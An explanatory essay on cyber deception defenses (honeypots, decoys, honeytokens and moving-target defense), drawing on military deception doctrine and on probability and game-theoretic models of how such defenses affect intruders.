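# Cyber deception and defenses that exploit attacker cognition

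## How deceptive defenses work and how they differ from hardening

Cyber deception defends a computer system by showing intruders false information about it in order to detect, delay, mislead or study them. The false information can be a server that does no real work, a password that opens nothing, or a document planted only for intruders to steal. Most computer security is instead attacker-agnostic hardening, in which engineers remove or block weaknesses in ways that do not depend on who attacks or how they think. Installing a software update is a common example.

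Deceptive defenses are older than most of the terms used to describe them. A US federal glossary from 1976 had an entry for planting apparent flaws in a system to catch or confuse intruders. In *Honeypots*, a primer whose distinctions later papers still use, Spitzner (2003) credits the modern idea to Cliff Stoll's book *The Cuckoo's Egg* and Bill Cheswick's paper "An Evening with Berferd". In 1991, while working at AT&T Bell Laboratories, Cheswick noticed someone trying to obtain a password file. He and his colleagues built a sealed-off environment for the attacker and watched his activity there for several months.

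### One intrusion, step by step

A hypothetical company that makes pump parts has thirty employees with laptops, an accounts server, a file server that holds the design drawings, and a gateway that staff use to connect from home.

The intruder gets in through a flaw in the gateway's software. Installing the vendor's patch would have stopped this attack, whoever attempted it. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports that exploited software flaws accounted for 32 percent of the intrusions that Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, investigated in 2025. But attackers routinely exploit a flaw before a patch for it exists, and Mandiant estimates the mean time to exploit at minus seven days. Another 11 percent of intrusions began with voice phishing, in which a caller talks an employee into giving access and there may be no faulty software to repair.

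Once inside, the intruder does not know what else is on the network, so they scan it by trying to connect to one address after another and noting which ones answer. One machine that answers is a fake that the company's administrator set up in an afternoon to look like an old backup server. No employee uses it, and the first connection to it sends the administrator an alarm.

Suppose nobody reads the first alarm. The intruder searches a laptop for saved passwords and finds several, including what looks like a database administrator's login in a text file. The account has never belonged to anyone, and trying to log in with it raises a second alarm.

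The intruder next tries to move to the file server, using a genuine stolen password. They find nothing at the address they noted during the scan, because the company reassigns its internal addresses every night. They have to scan again, which takes time and leads them past the fake backup server again. Hardening can also work at this stage. If the company has split its network into separate segments, or if the stolen password doesn't give access to the drawings, the intruder is stuck whatever they know or believe.

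Finally, the intruder finds the drawings and copies the folder. One of the files is a fake that contacts a company server when someone opens it. That alarm comes too late to prevent the theft, but it can help the company work out what was taken and how.

Dwell time is the time between an intruder's entry and discovery. In Mandiant's 2025 investigations, the median was 14 days, up from 11 the year before, and for cyber espionage it was 122 days. These figures leave out intrusions that nobody has noticed yet. In the pump company example, an alarm on the first day would have cut the dwell time to hours if someone had acted on it. That example is invented, so trials are needed to show whether decoys do this in real companies.

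### The tools and their names

The fake backup server is a honeypot, a system with no legitimate use that someone sets up to observe others probing it or breaking into it. Spitzner defines it as a resource "whose value lies in unauthorized or illicit use of that resource". A decoy is any fake asset placed among real ones, so the backup server is also a decoy, as is the administrator account that belongs to nobody. Companies that rent their computing from a cloud provider can create more kinds of decoy. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026) lists storage folders, access roles and stored secrets that a defender can fake at negligible running cost.

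A honeytoken, or canary token, is fake data that raises an alarm when someone uses it, such as the planted login or the false drawing. *Key Terms* (2022), a glossary from the American non-profit research organization MITRE, stresses what a honeytoken can reveal after a theft, including who the data came from and how it leaked.

Honeypots differ in how much an intruder can do with them. A low-interaction honeypot imitates only the surface of a service. Spitzner's example is Honeyd, a free program by Niels Provos that watches the unused addresses on a network. When someone tries to connect to one of them, Honeyd answers as if a machine were there. It gives plausible responses to the commands its script covers and an error message to most others. Honeyd can also imitate the low-level network behavior of a particular operating system, so that a scanning tool reports a Cisco router or a Windows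 web server where there is only a program. Such honeypots are cheap and fairly safe, since the intruder never reaches a real operating system. But they record little, and a skilled attacker can eventually recognize them.

A high-interaction honeypot is a real system, such as a Linux machine running a file-transfer server, with hidden software that records everything the intruder does. Spitzner points out that this design makes no assumptions about how an attacker will behave, so it can catch behavior that nobody expected. One such system recorded intruders sending coded commands to a back door over an obscure network protocol meant for voice traffic. An intruder who controls a real machine can also use it to attack others, so the operators put it behind a gateway that lets traffic in freely but restricts what goes out. *OllamaDrama* (2026), a honeypot study of attacks on exposed AI servers,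 also describes a medium-interaction level, which offers some of a system's functions.

Honeypots also differ in purpose. The pump company's backup server is a production decoy, meant to reveal or delay intruders in that company's own network. A research honeynet is a network of honeypots used to learn about attackers in general, and the volunteers of the Honeynet Project run such networks around the world. Production decoys tend to be low-interaction and research honeypots high-interaction, but Spitzner notes that either level of interaction can serve either purpose.

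The literature uses these terms inconsistently. MITRE's glossary limits "honeypot" to low-interaction environments. Ferguson-Walter (2022), in *Imposing a Cyber Penalty Against Attackers with Cyber Deception*, uses the word for elaborate, high-interaction ones and contrasts them with cheap decoys and honeytokens. She makes this contrast because keeping a honeypot safe, interesting and current takes more effort than many organizations can manage, while almost any network can have a few decoys. Studies that disagree about whether honeypots are too expensive may therefore both be correct, because they may be using different definitions.

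The nightly change of addresses is a moving-target defense, which changes addresses, memory layouts or configurations so that what an attacker has learned goes out of date. *WiP* (2024), a paper on combining several layers of deception, compares it to a casino dealer shuffling the deck to defeat card counters. Its example is MT6D, which keeps changing machines' addresses within the enormous address space of IPv6, the newer internet addressing scheme, even while connections are open. *Toward Proactive, Adaptive Defense* (2019), a survey of the field, sorts the methods into shuffling, diversity (using different components for the same job) and redundancy (keeping several copies of a component). It warns that redundancy without diversity can give the attacker more ways in.

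### Why a touch raises an alarm

Ordinary intrusion detection has to pick a few hostile events out of many legitimate ones, and it both misses attacks and raises false alarms. A decoy avoids most of this problem because legitimate users have no reason to touch a fake asset. Any contact is therefore suspicious, and the software needs no description of what an attack looks like. It can detect new attack methods, and it still works when the attacker's traffic is encrypted. Spitzner illustrates the gain with a system that produces ten alerts a day instead of 10,000, though he does not present these figures as measurements.

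The premise that any contact with a decoy is suspicious usually holds, but it has exceptions. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* calls any contact suspicious "by construction", while Spitzner says it is "most likely" unauthorized. Employees who don't know about a decoy may open it out of curiosity, and the company's own inventory software may connect to every machine it can find. How alarming a contact is also depends on where the decoy sits. Automated attacks scan whole networks at random, so a honeypot on the open internet will receive hostile visits that aren't aimed at its owner in particular. Contact with a decoy deep inside a company network is much more alarming, because whoever made it has already got into the network or works at the company.

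A lack of alerts is harder to interpret, because a honeypot records only what touches it. An intruder who goes straight from the laptop to the file server touches no decoys and triggers no alert. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Plugs Gap in Cyber-Deception Guidance* reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre concluded from a pilot scheme that badly configured deception tools may miss threats, create a false sense of security and even help attackers into the network.

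The premise concerns only the company's employees, so an administrator can rely on it without a theory of the intruder's character, plans or habits of thought. The administrator needs some theory of intruders only when choosing where to put the decoy and what to call it.

### Four benefits that need separate evidence

The claim that deception "works" can mean at least four things. The first is that it detects intrusions, so the defender learns that someone is inside. Evidence for this would show that alarms come early enough to be useful and are rarely false.

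Delay means the intruder needs more time or effort. A pure example is LaBrea Tarpit, a program that answers connection attempts on unused addresses. It then reports that it has no room to receive data, and a quirk of the internet's transmission protocol keeps the scanning program waiting. To show delay, an experimenter has to compare intruders on a network with the deception and on a similar network without it.

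With misdirection, the intruder attacks fakes or steals false data while the real assets stay untouched. Mathematical models can estimate how much of this to expect from numbers alone when, for example, half the machines on a network are fake. Any further effect has to come from the fakes being more attractive than the real machines, or from the intruder's confusion.

The last benefit is intelligence about attackers' tools and methods. It may come from a research honeynet that protects nobody directly, and it helps defenders only if someone uses it to improve another defense.

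MITRE's *Starter Kit Contents*, an introduction to its deception framework, groups the aims in nearly the same way: to expose intruders, to affect their operations, and to elicit information from them. "Affect" covers both delay and misdirection, which are worth distinguishing because an intruder can lose a day without ever attacking a decoy.

A single defense can provide one benefit but not another. In one of Ferguson-Walter's early tests, professional attackers received the decoy system's user guide beforehand. They avoided setting off alarms, but only by falling back on slower, older methods, so the defenders lost detection but kept some delay. By contrast, the planted login in the pump company can reveal an intruder within seconds but hardly slows them down.

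Spitzner adds deterrence, in which attackers who know a company uses honeypots may go elsewhere. Few defenders seem to try this, since 90 percent of organizations prefer not to advertise their use of deception, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

### Removing a way in, or changing a belief

Deceptive defenses differ from hardening in that they depend on what the intruder believes about the network. A decoy server loses nearly all its value once the intruder knows which machine it is, whereas a patched gateway stays closed even to someone who has read the patch. Moving-target defense lies in between. The intruder may know that the addresses change every night, but their old map is still useless as long as they cannot predict the new addresses. *WiP* therefore calls such defenses "not necessarily deceptive", though deception can strengthen them by hiding how the changes work.

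*Developing Cyber-Resilient Systems*, a guide from the US standards institute NIST, makes a similar distinction. It lists 14 techniques for keeping systems working under attack or other adversity. Twelve of them can also help against threats that involve no adversary. For example, a spare copy of the data is as useful after a flood as after a break-in. The other two, deception and unpredictability, apply only to adversaries. A fake server works by changing what an attacker believes, so it doesn't help against a power failure.

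Deception and hardening do not replace each other. The pump company's decoy leaves the flaw in the gateway open to the next intruder, and Spitzner says that honeypots work alongside existing technologies and do not replace them. Deception is most useful where defenders cannot patch, either because no patch exists yet or because the system is too old to update. MITRE suggests placing decoys around such old systems to draw intruders away. It also warns against installing decoys and then forgetting them. In its planning process, defenders decide what the adversary should perceive and how they should react, which installing a patch does not require.

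Those questions bear on an AI safety proposal for domain-restricted AI, a system that its developers deliberately limit to subjects such as science and engineering, without models of people or of itself. Proponents hope that an AI that knows little about human minds would be poorly equipped to manipulate them. The restriction would make such a system less effective at network defense if a good part of that work depends on predicting what an intruder will believe, even though the work looks like engineering that it could safely be given. How much less effective depends on which defenses need a model of the attacker and how much they add to hardening.

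## What military deception doctrine contributes and where the transfer fails

Network defenders took much of their planning advice from the study of war. *Cheating and Deception* (Bell and Whaley, 1982) says that every deception hides something real and shows something false, and it names three ways of doing each. Many defenders still use this classification. The table gives one example of each way from the world wars and one from a computer network.

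| Technique | What the deceiver does | In war | On a network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masking | Makes the real thing invisible | Before El Alamein in 1942, British troops lined old trenches with petrol cans, which cast no new shadows | An operator conceals the recording software inside a honeypot |
| Repackaging | Disguises the real thing as something else | The same army put truck-shaped covers over its tanks | An administrator makes a database server look like a print server |
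| Dazzling | Confuses the observer about the real thing | Navies painted ships in clashing stripes that made their course hard to judge | A server answers on every possible connection point, so a scan cannot pick out the real services |
| Mimicking | Imitates something real | An actor posed as General Montgomery before D-Day | Honeyd answers like a Cisco router |
| Inventing | Fabricates something that never existed | The Allies built up a largely fictitious army group in southeast England in 1944 | A company plants a login for a database administrator who does not exist |
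| Decoying | Draws attention away from the real thing | British crews lit fires in open country to lure bombers away from cities | An administrator puts a tempting fake archive far from the real files |

"Decoying" here is narrower than the security term "decoy" because it covers only fakes that draw attention away from something real. Most deceptions combine several techniques. The pump company's fake backup server, for example, mimics a machine and hides an alarm. Neil Rowe, in *A Taxonomy of Deception in Cyberspace*, found network counterparts for all six techniques but judged classifications of this kind not detailed enough. The list can help a planner notice options but not predict which will work on a particular intruder.

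### The planners' rules

Military planners use deception to influence the enemy's decisions, so a false belief is useful only if it leads the enemy to move troops, hold them back or wait. In *Stratagem*, a study of surprise in war, Whaley (1969) counted 28 German divisions in the Balkans on D-Day with no Allied divisions facing them. They were guarding against a landing that never came, although Yugoslav partisans also kept some of them busy. Whaley could not establish whether the British had deliberately fed the fear of a landing, but he thought the result was a good model of what a deception should achieve, because German troops were in the wrong place. A false belief can also fail to influence decisions on a network, where an intruder may believe that a fake server holds payroll data but ignore it because they are looking for engineering drawings.

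Planners also build on what the enemy already expects. Magruder's principle holds that strengthening an existing belief is easier than changing it. It is named after John Magruder, a Confederate general who in 1862 marched the same troops back and forth in view of a Union army whose commander already thought he was outnumbered. Expectations can also come from experience. *Deception*, an article by Davis and Grabo in the CIA's in-house journal, describes how the Soviet Union announced military exercises in 1968 as cover for its invasion of Czechoslovakia. Many American analysts accepted the announcements because every earlier one had been true. Whaley's cases also fit the principle. The victim had some warning in every case, and according to the editor's introduction to the article, Whaley could attribute only four of 61 strategic surprises to the attacker's secrecy.

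A third rule is to control several channels, because a competent enemy checks one source against another. Dummy equipment, radio traffic and double agents all supported the story of the fictitious army group of 1944. A fake server needs the same kind of support. An intruder has reason to doubt a backup server that has supposedly run for ten years but holds no backups and receives no traffic.

Finally, the deceiver needs feedback on whether the enemy believes the story. The British had unusually good feedback in the Second World War because they could read much of Germany's enciphered radio traffic. A honeypot's operator can see every command an intruder types but not the reason for it. An intruder who logs out after two minutes may have recognized the fake, lost interest, or left for an unrelated reason.

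### What Whaley's battles can show

Whaley's study is the main statistical support for the claim that deception works in war. He looked for every case between 1914 and 1968 in which strategic surprise or strategic deception opened a war, campaign or major battle, and found 68. "Strategic" meant roughly that the effects reached beyond the local battlefield to the victim's mobilization, deployments or overall plans. He added 47 smaller, tactical examples and 53 operations that involved neither surprise nor deception, for a total of 168.

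His main table covers 67 of the strategic cases. In 49 of them the attacker used deception and achieved surprise, in 11 the attacker achieved surprise without deception, and in seven the deception produced no surprise. The attacker therefore used deception in 82 percent of the strategic surprises. For the tactical examples the figure was 57 percent.

Whaley presented further results at a seminar for American military planners in 1972. According to the editor's introduction to Davis and Grabo's article, attackers who achieved surprise inflicted an average of 15 casualties for each one they suffered, compared with 1.7 without surprise. Attackers were defeated in one of 50 attacks that achieved intense surprise and in 30 of 50 attacks without surprise. Whaley also told the planners that deception made surprise eight times more likely.

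That last claim is much weaker than it sounds because of how he chose the cases. The list of 68 includes only operations that involved surprise, deception or both, so every listed operation without deception must have involved surprise. To learn whether deception makes surprise more likely, we also need to know how many operations involved neither.

The 53 additional operations only appear to fill that gap. Adding them to Whaley's strategic and tactical cases gives a surprise rate of 88 percent for operations with deception and 36 percent for those without. But Whaley picked the 53 as illustrations. If he had picked 500 such battles, the 36 percent would have fallen to 6 percent, and deception would have looked far more powerful only because of his selection.

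Whaley's search method may also have inflated the overlap between deception and surprise. In an introduction to the 2007 reprint, he explains that only six cases reached him already labelled as deception. About halfway through the research, he began looking closely for deception whenever a source reported surprise. He was therefore more likely to find a deception that had worked than one that nobody had noticed. Armies with the time and staff to plan a deception may also have been better prepared in other ways, which would help explain their lighter losses.

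Skeffington, in *Military Deception in Focus*, avoided the selection problem by drawing a random sample of 40 historical battles. He found deception in 30 to 53 percent of operations, which he contrasts with earlier estimates of over 80 percent. His figure and Whaley's 82 percent could both be right, because his is a share of all operations and Whaley's is a share of surprises. The two figures are consistent with deception helping attackers achieve surprise, but they do not establish how much it helps.

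Whaley knew that his theory needed a better test and suggested running matched war games with and without deception. Security researchers later did something close to this in the Tularosa study, a controlled experiment with professional red teamers, whom organizations hire to test systems by attacking them.

### From the battlefield to the network

The first tools borrowed the idea of deception but little of the planning. In the late 1990s Fred Cohen, an American computer scientist who had studied the history of military deception, released the Deception ToolKit, a free set of scripts that made an ordinary machine appear to have many well-known security holes. The scripts applied Magruder's principle in a simple way, since attackers were already looking for those holes. Cohen also reserved a network port where a machine could announce that it was running deceptive software. He hoped that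 attackers would learn to check the port and leave, and that owners could then deter them with the announcement alone.

In 1980 the US Naval Postgraduate School sent the CIA *Multidisciplinary Perspectives on Military Deception*, a report by Daniel, Herbig and colleagues. Its contributors included Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran who applied psychological experiments on human judgment to intelligence analysis. Heuer argued that people tend to see what they expect to see, and that a first impression can survive even after they learn that the evidence for it was false. Analysts also tend to overlook the significance of missing evidence.

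Jim Yuill, Dorothy Denning and Fred Feer applied Heuer's work to computer intruders in the mid-2000s. Heuer's account implies that an intruder who has decided a machine is an ordinary file server will tend to explain away small oddities in its behavior. It also implies that the defender should get the first few minutes of contact right, because the intruder forms that impression then. This was an argument by analogy from students and intelligence analysts to hackers. It gave researchers a hypothesis to test, but not evidence that hackers at work make the same errors to the same degree.

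In January 2012, Kristin Heckman and colleagues at MITRE tried out military deception methods in a war game. The attacking team had stolen credentials without the defenders' knowledge, and an experimental security tool failed to keep the team away from real mission information. Heckman and colleagues reported that traditional denial and deception still kept the real information from the attackers and gave them false information on a fake command system. The result is encouraging, but it comes from a single exercise, with no comparison game in which the defenders used no deception. The group later adapted Whaley's ten-step planning process for computer networks.

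MITRE launched its current framework, Engage, in March 2022. It too refines Whaley's ten steps, according to MITRE's *10-Step Process* (2022). In MITRE's *A Practical Guide to Adversary Engagement* (2022), defenders choose how the adversary should react before they choose what the adversary should perceive, which applies the military rule about decisions. An administrator who began with the perception might build a convincing decoy server that no intruder had reason to touch.

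The pump company could use the process as follows:

1. The administrator gathers what the company knows about likely intruders and about itself. Other manufacturers report that a group has been breaking in through remote-access gateways and stealing design drawings.
2. The administrator sets an objective, which is to learn of such an intrusion within a day.
3. The reaction wanted from the intruder is an attempt to log in to a fake drawing archive.
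4. For that to happen, the intruder should believe that the company keeps its older drawings on a neglected server.
5. The channels for this story are a saved password on several laptops, an entry in the company's directory of machines and some dull but plausible files.
6. The operation will count as a success if an alarm reaches the administrator within an hour of the first login. The administrator also fixes conditions for stopping it, such as an attempt to attack another company from the server.
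7. The administrator puts the server on the network.
8. When someone logs in, the administrator works out from the records which laptop they came from and what tools they used.
9. The company uses those findings to close the intruder's route and improve its other defenses.
10. Afterwards the administrator reviews what went wrong. Two alarms came from a curious engineer, for example, so the directory entry needs changing.

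The decoy is no more advanced than the one the administrator set up in an afternoon, but planning adds a reason for its placement and a way to tell whether it has failed. According to the launch announcement, MITRE developed Engage with the help of focus groups and its own operations. Those are reasonable ways to write a guide, but they do not test whether planned operations catch more intruders than decoys an administrator scatters around a network.

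### How far the analogy holds

Whaley's evidence is mostly about attackers who used deception to surprise an enemy at a time they chose. A network defender is the one being attacked and usually doesn't know when the attack will begin. Whaley suspected that his theory held for operations of any size and complexity, but he listed this as a hypothesis for later research. Rowe and Rothstein's *Two Taxonomies of Deception for Attacks on Information Systems* draws analogies from conventional war for both offense and defense. The best argument for doing so is that a company controls the network in which the intruder has to operate. An administrator can build almost everything the intruder sees, which no general could do with the landscape in front of an enemy scout.

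A wartime deception also needs to last only until the battle, while a company has to keep its decoys convincing for years. Software goes out of date, the real machines around the decoys change, and attackers can tell one another how to recognize a product. Still, some wartime deceptions worked for a long time without being very good. Germany kept the British expecting an invasion for more than a year after Hitler had cancelled it, through a campaign Whaley calls "flimsy". He also credits Britain's successes more to persistence than to ingenuity. And each new intruder may be seeing a company's decoys for the first time. This is a fairly strong case that cheap decoys can keep working, but a weaker one for elaborate decoys, which organizations have to pay to maintain whether or not anyone attacks.

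False information can mislead the defender's own side too. An engineer might save real drawings to a fake archive, or a new administrator might spend a morning trying to repair it. Armies faced the same danger and found ways to limit it. Whaley noticed, for example, that the BBC could insert false items into its news only very occasionally, because it would otherwise have lost the credibility that made its broadcasts valuable. The equivalent rule for a company is to keep fakes out of any system that employees rely on. The company can also give a few people a list of the decoys, although an intruder who steals the list will learn where they all are.

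The most serious difficulty is that network defenders seldom know whom they are deceiving. British planners studied a single enemy with a known leader and commanders, and an intelligence service whose habits they could learn. A company on the internet faces criminals, spies, bored teenagers and many automated programs. Proponents of the military approach reply that planners don't need to know the individual, because most intruders scan for machines and search for passwords, whatever their nationality or motives. Whaley's finding that deceivers nearly always succeeded, however sophisticated their victims, also suggests that a crude deception may be enough.

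This reply works for human intruders who follow those routines, but it gives up much of what made the doctrine distinctive. An administrator who relies on intruders searching for passwords doesn't need to know what they fear or expect. The reply also does little to show that Heuer's psychology applies to automated attacks. A program that tries the same password at every address forms no first impression and has no commander to mislead. It can still hit a decoy, but its chance of doing so depends mainly on how many of the addresses are fake.

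## What mathematical models predict for decoys and moving targets

If an intruder tries machines at random, we can work out the chance that they touch a decoy by counting. Suppose a network has 50 real machines and 50 decoys that look just like them, and the intruder tries five different machines. The first is real with probability 50/100. If it is, 49 of the remaining 99 machines are real, so the second is real with probability 49/99, and so on. The chance of avoiding every decoy is

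50/100 × 49/99 × 48/98 × 47/97 × 46/96 ≈ 0.028,

or about 3 percent. In general, with R real machines, D decoys and k tries,

P(no decoy touched) = C(R, k) / C(R + D, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n.

Fingerprinting, or telling a honeypot from a real system by small differences in behavior, makes decoys much less effective. If the intruder can recognize and skip 45 of the 50 decoys, the chance of avoiding the other five rises to 61 percent. The intruder then first touches a decoy on about the ninth try, on average, instead of the second.

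The pump company has 33 real machines and one decoy. An intruder who tries five machines has a 15 percent chance of touching the decoy. With ten decoys, the chance of touching at least one would be 75 percent. The intruder in the earlier story scanned every address, so they were certain to touch the decoy.

The formula assumes that the intruder picks at random, cannot tell the remaining decoys from real machines, and makes a fixed number of tries. *Optimally Blending Honeypots into Production Networks* (2024) drops the first two assumptions. In its model, the attacker assigns each computer a perceived value and a probability of being a honeypot, then goes through the computers in order of priority and skips each one with that probability.

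In a model of this kind, the defender can have the advantage even when the decoys are poor. Suppose an intruder considers all 50 decoys and has a 90 percent chance of recognizing each one. If those chances are independent, the intruder recognizes all 50 only 0.5 percent of the time. But the chances are unlikely to be independent if the company bought 50 copies of one product, because a tool that recognizes one copy will probably recognize them all. Several kinds of mediocre decoy may therefore protect a network better than many copies of a good one.

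*Evaluating Deception and Moving Target Defense with Network Attack Simulation* (2023) used programmed attackers instead of a formula. In a network of ten machines, two honeypots cut the attacker's chance of finding and exploiting every vulnerable machine from 77 to 34 percent. The attacker's success rate depends on what counts as success. In another comparison, the attacker compromised at least one sensitive machine 82 percent of the time but all three only 41 percent of the time, and losing one may be enough to ruin a company. The attackers did only what the researchers programmed them to do, so the percentages are predictions about real intruders that still need testing.

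### False alarms when intrusions are rare

Bayes' rule gives the probability that an alarm is genuine:

P(intrusion | alarm) = P(I) × P(A | I) / [P(I) × P(A | I) + P(not I) × P(A | not I)]

Here P(I) is the share of events that belong to an intrusion, P(A | I) is the chance that such an event raises an alarm, and P(A | not I) is the chance that a harmless event does.

Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, applied the rule to an imaginary site with a few dozen computers. The site produces a million log records a day and has two attempted intrusions, each of which leaves traces in ten records, so only 20 records in the million are hostile. A detector that catches all 20 and wrongly flags one harmless record in 100,000 raises about ten false alarms a day, so about two thirds of its alarms are genuine. If it wrongly flags one in 1,000, it raises about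 1,000 false alarms a day, and only 2 percent of its alarms are genuine.

Even a detector that is right about 99.9 percent of harmless records can raise far more false alarms than genuine ones, because harmless records vastly outnumber hostile ones. Catching more intrusions hardly helps. At the lower false-alarm rate, catching 100 percent of hostile records instead of 70 percent raises the share of genuine alarms only from 58 to 66 percent. Axelsson knew of no experiments on how security staff respond to false alarms, but studies of power station and paper mill operators suggested to him that most would have lost all faith in a device by the time half its alarms were false.

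A decoy raises few false alarms because most harmless events never touch it. Suppose that a decoy at Axelsson's site catches only half the intrusions, or one a day, and that an employee or an inventory program touches it by mistake once a month. It then raises about 30 true alarms for each false one, so about 97 percent of its alarms are genuine, although it misses far more intrusions than the detector does.

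But two intrusions a day is a high rate. Suppose the pump company suffers one a year and its decoy catches half of them. Over ten years, the decoy raises five true alarms and, at one false alarm a month, 120 false ones. Only 4 percent of its alarms are genuine, far below the near-certainty that sellers of decoys tend to promise. The administrator can still investigate every alarm, because there is only about one a month. If we group Axelsson's records into 100,000 events a day, a detector that wrongly flags one event in 1,000 would raise 365,000 false alarms over the ten years. When intrusions are rare, the main benefit of a decoy is that it raises few alarms, though the administrator still has to check each one.

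### How much a moving target gains

Suppose an intruder has to guess a secret that can take N equally likely values, such as the address of a particular machine. If the secret stays fixed, the intruder can cross off each wrong guess. The right value is equally likely to come first, second or last in their list, so the average number of probes is

(1 + 2 + … + N) / N = (N + 1) / 2.

Now suppose the defender redraws the secret at random after every probe. Crossing off wrong guesses no longer helps, and each probe succeeds with probability 1/N. Let E be the average number of probes needed. The intruder always makes one probe, and with probability 1 − 1/N they are then back where they started, so

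E = 1 + (1 − 1/N) × E, which gives E = N.

The defender can do no better than redraw after every probe, because further changes between probes make no difference. A moving target therefore at most doubles the work of an intruder who is purely guessing.

In *On the Effectiveness of Address-Space Randomization*, Shacham, Page and colleagues (2004) derived this result for a defense that places parts of a program at random positions in memory. On the 32-bit Linux system they tested, the position an attacker had to guess had only 65,536 possible values. Their attack needed 32,768 probes on average and took an average of 216 seconds over ten trials. Redrawing the position after every probe would have raised the average time to about seven minutes.

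Increasing N, the number of possible values, helps much more. Shacham and colleagues expected 64-bit machines to offer at least 40 bits of randomness, or about a trillion values. At the speed of their attack, finding the right value would take over a century on average, even if the secret never moved.

Changing machines' addresses does little to stop an intruder who makes few probes. *FRVM* (2018), a proposal for giving machines changing virtual addresses, calculates that an intruder who makes as many probes as there are addresses will still miss a given machine about 37 percent of the time. With fixed addresses, the intruder would be certain to find it. With a tenth as many probes, the chance of finding it is 10 percent if addresses are fixed and 9.5 percent if they change.

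The gain also shrinks when the intruder has many suitable targets. In a network with 254 usable addresses, finding one particular machine takes an average of 127.5 probes if the addresses are fixed and 254 if they change after every probe. Finding any one of the pump company's 33 machines takes an average of 7.5 probes with fixed addresses and 7.7 with changing ones. *Analysis of Network Address Shuffling as a Moving Target Defense* (Carroll, Crouse and colleagues, 2014) reached a similar conclusion from probability models, simulations and recorded network traffic. It found shuffling acceptable when a few vulnerable systems sit in a large address space, but noted that it has drawbacks for legitimate users.

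Moving targets are more useful when intruders need time to use what they have learned. If the pump company changes its addresses every 24 hours and an intruder scans the network at a random moment, the chance that the scan results are out of date six hours later is 6/24, or 25 percent. The chance is 100 percent after a day but only 0.7 percent after ten minutes, so an automated attack that immediately uses what it finds is barely affected. Shacham and colleagues also accept that frequent changes can limit the damage when a secret has leaked.

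Evans, Nguyen-Tuong and Knight's *Effectiveness of Moving Target Defenses* sorts attacks by what the attacker needs to learn. Some attacks don't require the secret that the defense changes, such as the program's location in memory. For example, moving the program doesn't stop someone who abuses a flaw in a website's database queries. If the attacker has to guess the secret, changing it at most doubles the time the attack takes. If the attacker first tricks the program into revealing the secret, the defender has to change it before the attacker uses it, which may be within a fraction of a second.

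They see the most promise in defending against attackers who learn a secret piece by piece. Their example is a four-byte key, which has about 4.3 billion possible values. An attacker who can test one byte at a time needs at most 256 probes for each, so finding the whole key takes at most 1,024 probes and 514 on average. If the defender changes the key every 100 probes, the attacker has to find all four bytes between changes. The chance of doing so in any one period is C(100, 4) / 256⁴, or about 1 in 1,100, so the average rises to around 110,000 probes.

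That is a gain of more than 200-fold, but at the speed of the attack by Shacham and colleagues, the attacker would still need only about 12 minutes. Evans and colleagues therefore judge changes every 50 or 100 probes ineffective. Changing the key every four probes would force the attacker to guess all four bytes in a row, with a 1 in 4.3 billion chance of success on each attempt. They reported that changing such keys every tenth of a second slowed programs by 14 percent on average, so frequent changes may be practical for some systems.

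The benefits of decoys and moving addresses also overlap. In *Evaluating Deception and Moving Target Defense with Network Attack Simulation*, the interval between address changes made less difference when there were more honeypots. A company that already has many decoys may therefore gain little from changing the addresses of its real machines.

These calculations involve no psychology, so they apply equally to a person, a script or an AI, provided the defender has reasonable estimates of how many probes the attacker makes, how quickly the attacker uses what it learns, and how well it recognizes fakes.

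### Six types of deception

Researchers use game theory to predict how an attacker will respond to a defense they know about, which counting cannot do. Game theory studies how decision-makers act when each one's result depends on what the others do. *A Game-Theoretic Taxonomy and Survey of Defensive Deception for Cybersecurity and Privacy* (Pawlick, Colbert and Zhu, 2017) reviews 24 articles that apply it to defensive deception and sorts the defenses into six types.

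| Type | What the defender does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Perturbation | Adds noise to the protected information itself | A phone reports a slightly wrong location |
| Moving-target defense | Changes the protected system over time or at random | The pump company reassigns its addresses every night |
| Obfuscation | Hides real information among fake information | A browser add-on sends random searches alongside the user's own |
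| Mixing | Exchanges things among many users so that nobody can link them to their owners | Cars swap identifiers at a junction |
| Honey-x | Presents something false as a valuable asset | A company sets up a honeypot or plants a honeytoken |
| Attacker engagement | Responds to an attacker over a long period | A defender lets an intruder stay in order to learn more about them |

The defender hides something true in the first four types and tries to create a particular false belief in the last two, as Bell and Whaley's planners did when they showed something false. Pawlick and colleagues count moving-target defense as deception because they define deception to include keeping someone from learning the truth.

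The type of deception also depends on its purpose. A fake server meant to lure intruders is honey-x, while an identical server meant only to make the real ones harder to find is obfuscation. The purpose affects the choice of model. Some researchers use signaling games for lures because the model has to represent what the attacker believes about the server.

### A signaling game with real and fake machines

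In a signaling game, one player knows something that the other doesn't and sends a message about it, which may be false. Carroll and Grosu applied this kind of game to honeypots in *A game theoretic investigation of deception in network security*. In their model, the defender can disguise a honeypot as a normal system or a normal system as a honeypot. An administrator might make a real server look like a honeypot by giving it some of the signs of a well-known honeypot program.

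This model follows *Deception by Design* (Pawlick and Zhu, 2015) but uses simpler payoffs. A network has 100 machines, and the defender and attacker both know how many are honeypots. The defender labels each machine "normal" or "honeypot", truthfully or not, and the choice of label doesn't directly affect the defender's payoff. The attacker sees the label and either attacks the machine or leaves it alone.

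| | Real machine | Honeypot |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker attacks | Attacker +2, defender −10 | Attacker −3, defender +1 |
| Attacker leaves it alone | Both 0 | Both 0 |

A solution is an equilibrium in which neither player can do better by changing strategy alone, and the attacker's conclusions from the labels follow Bayes' rule.

In equilibrium, the labels cannot influence the attacker. If the attacker attacked "normal" machines more often than "honeypot" ones, the defender would label every real machine "honeypot" and every honeypot "normal". The attacker would realize this and switch to machines labelled "honeypot". If the attacker instead preferred machines labelled "honeypot", the defender would label every machine truthfully, and the attacker would again switch. Pawlick and Zhu likewise find no equilibrium in which the defender tells the truth.

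The attacker therefore decides whether to attack based on the overall share of honeypots. The attacker gains on average from attacking if twice the number of real machines exceeds three times the number of honeypots, that is, if fewer than 40 percent of machines are honeypots. Above 40 percent the attacker leaves every machine alone, and at exactly 40 percent they are indifferent.

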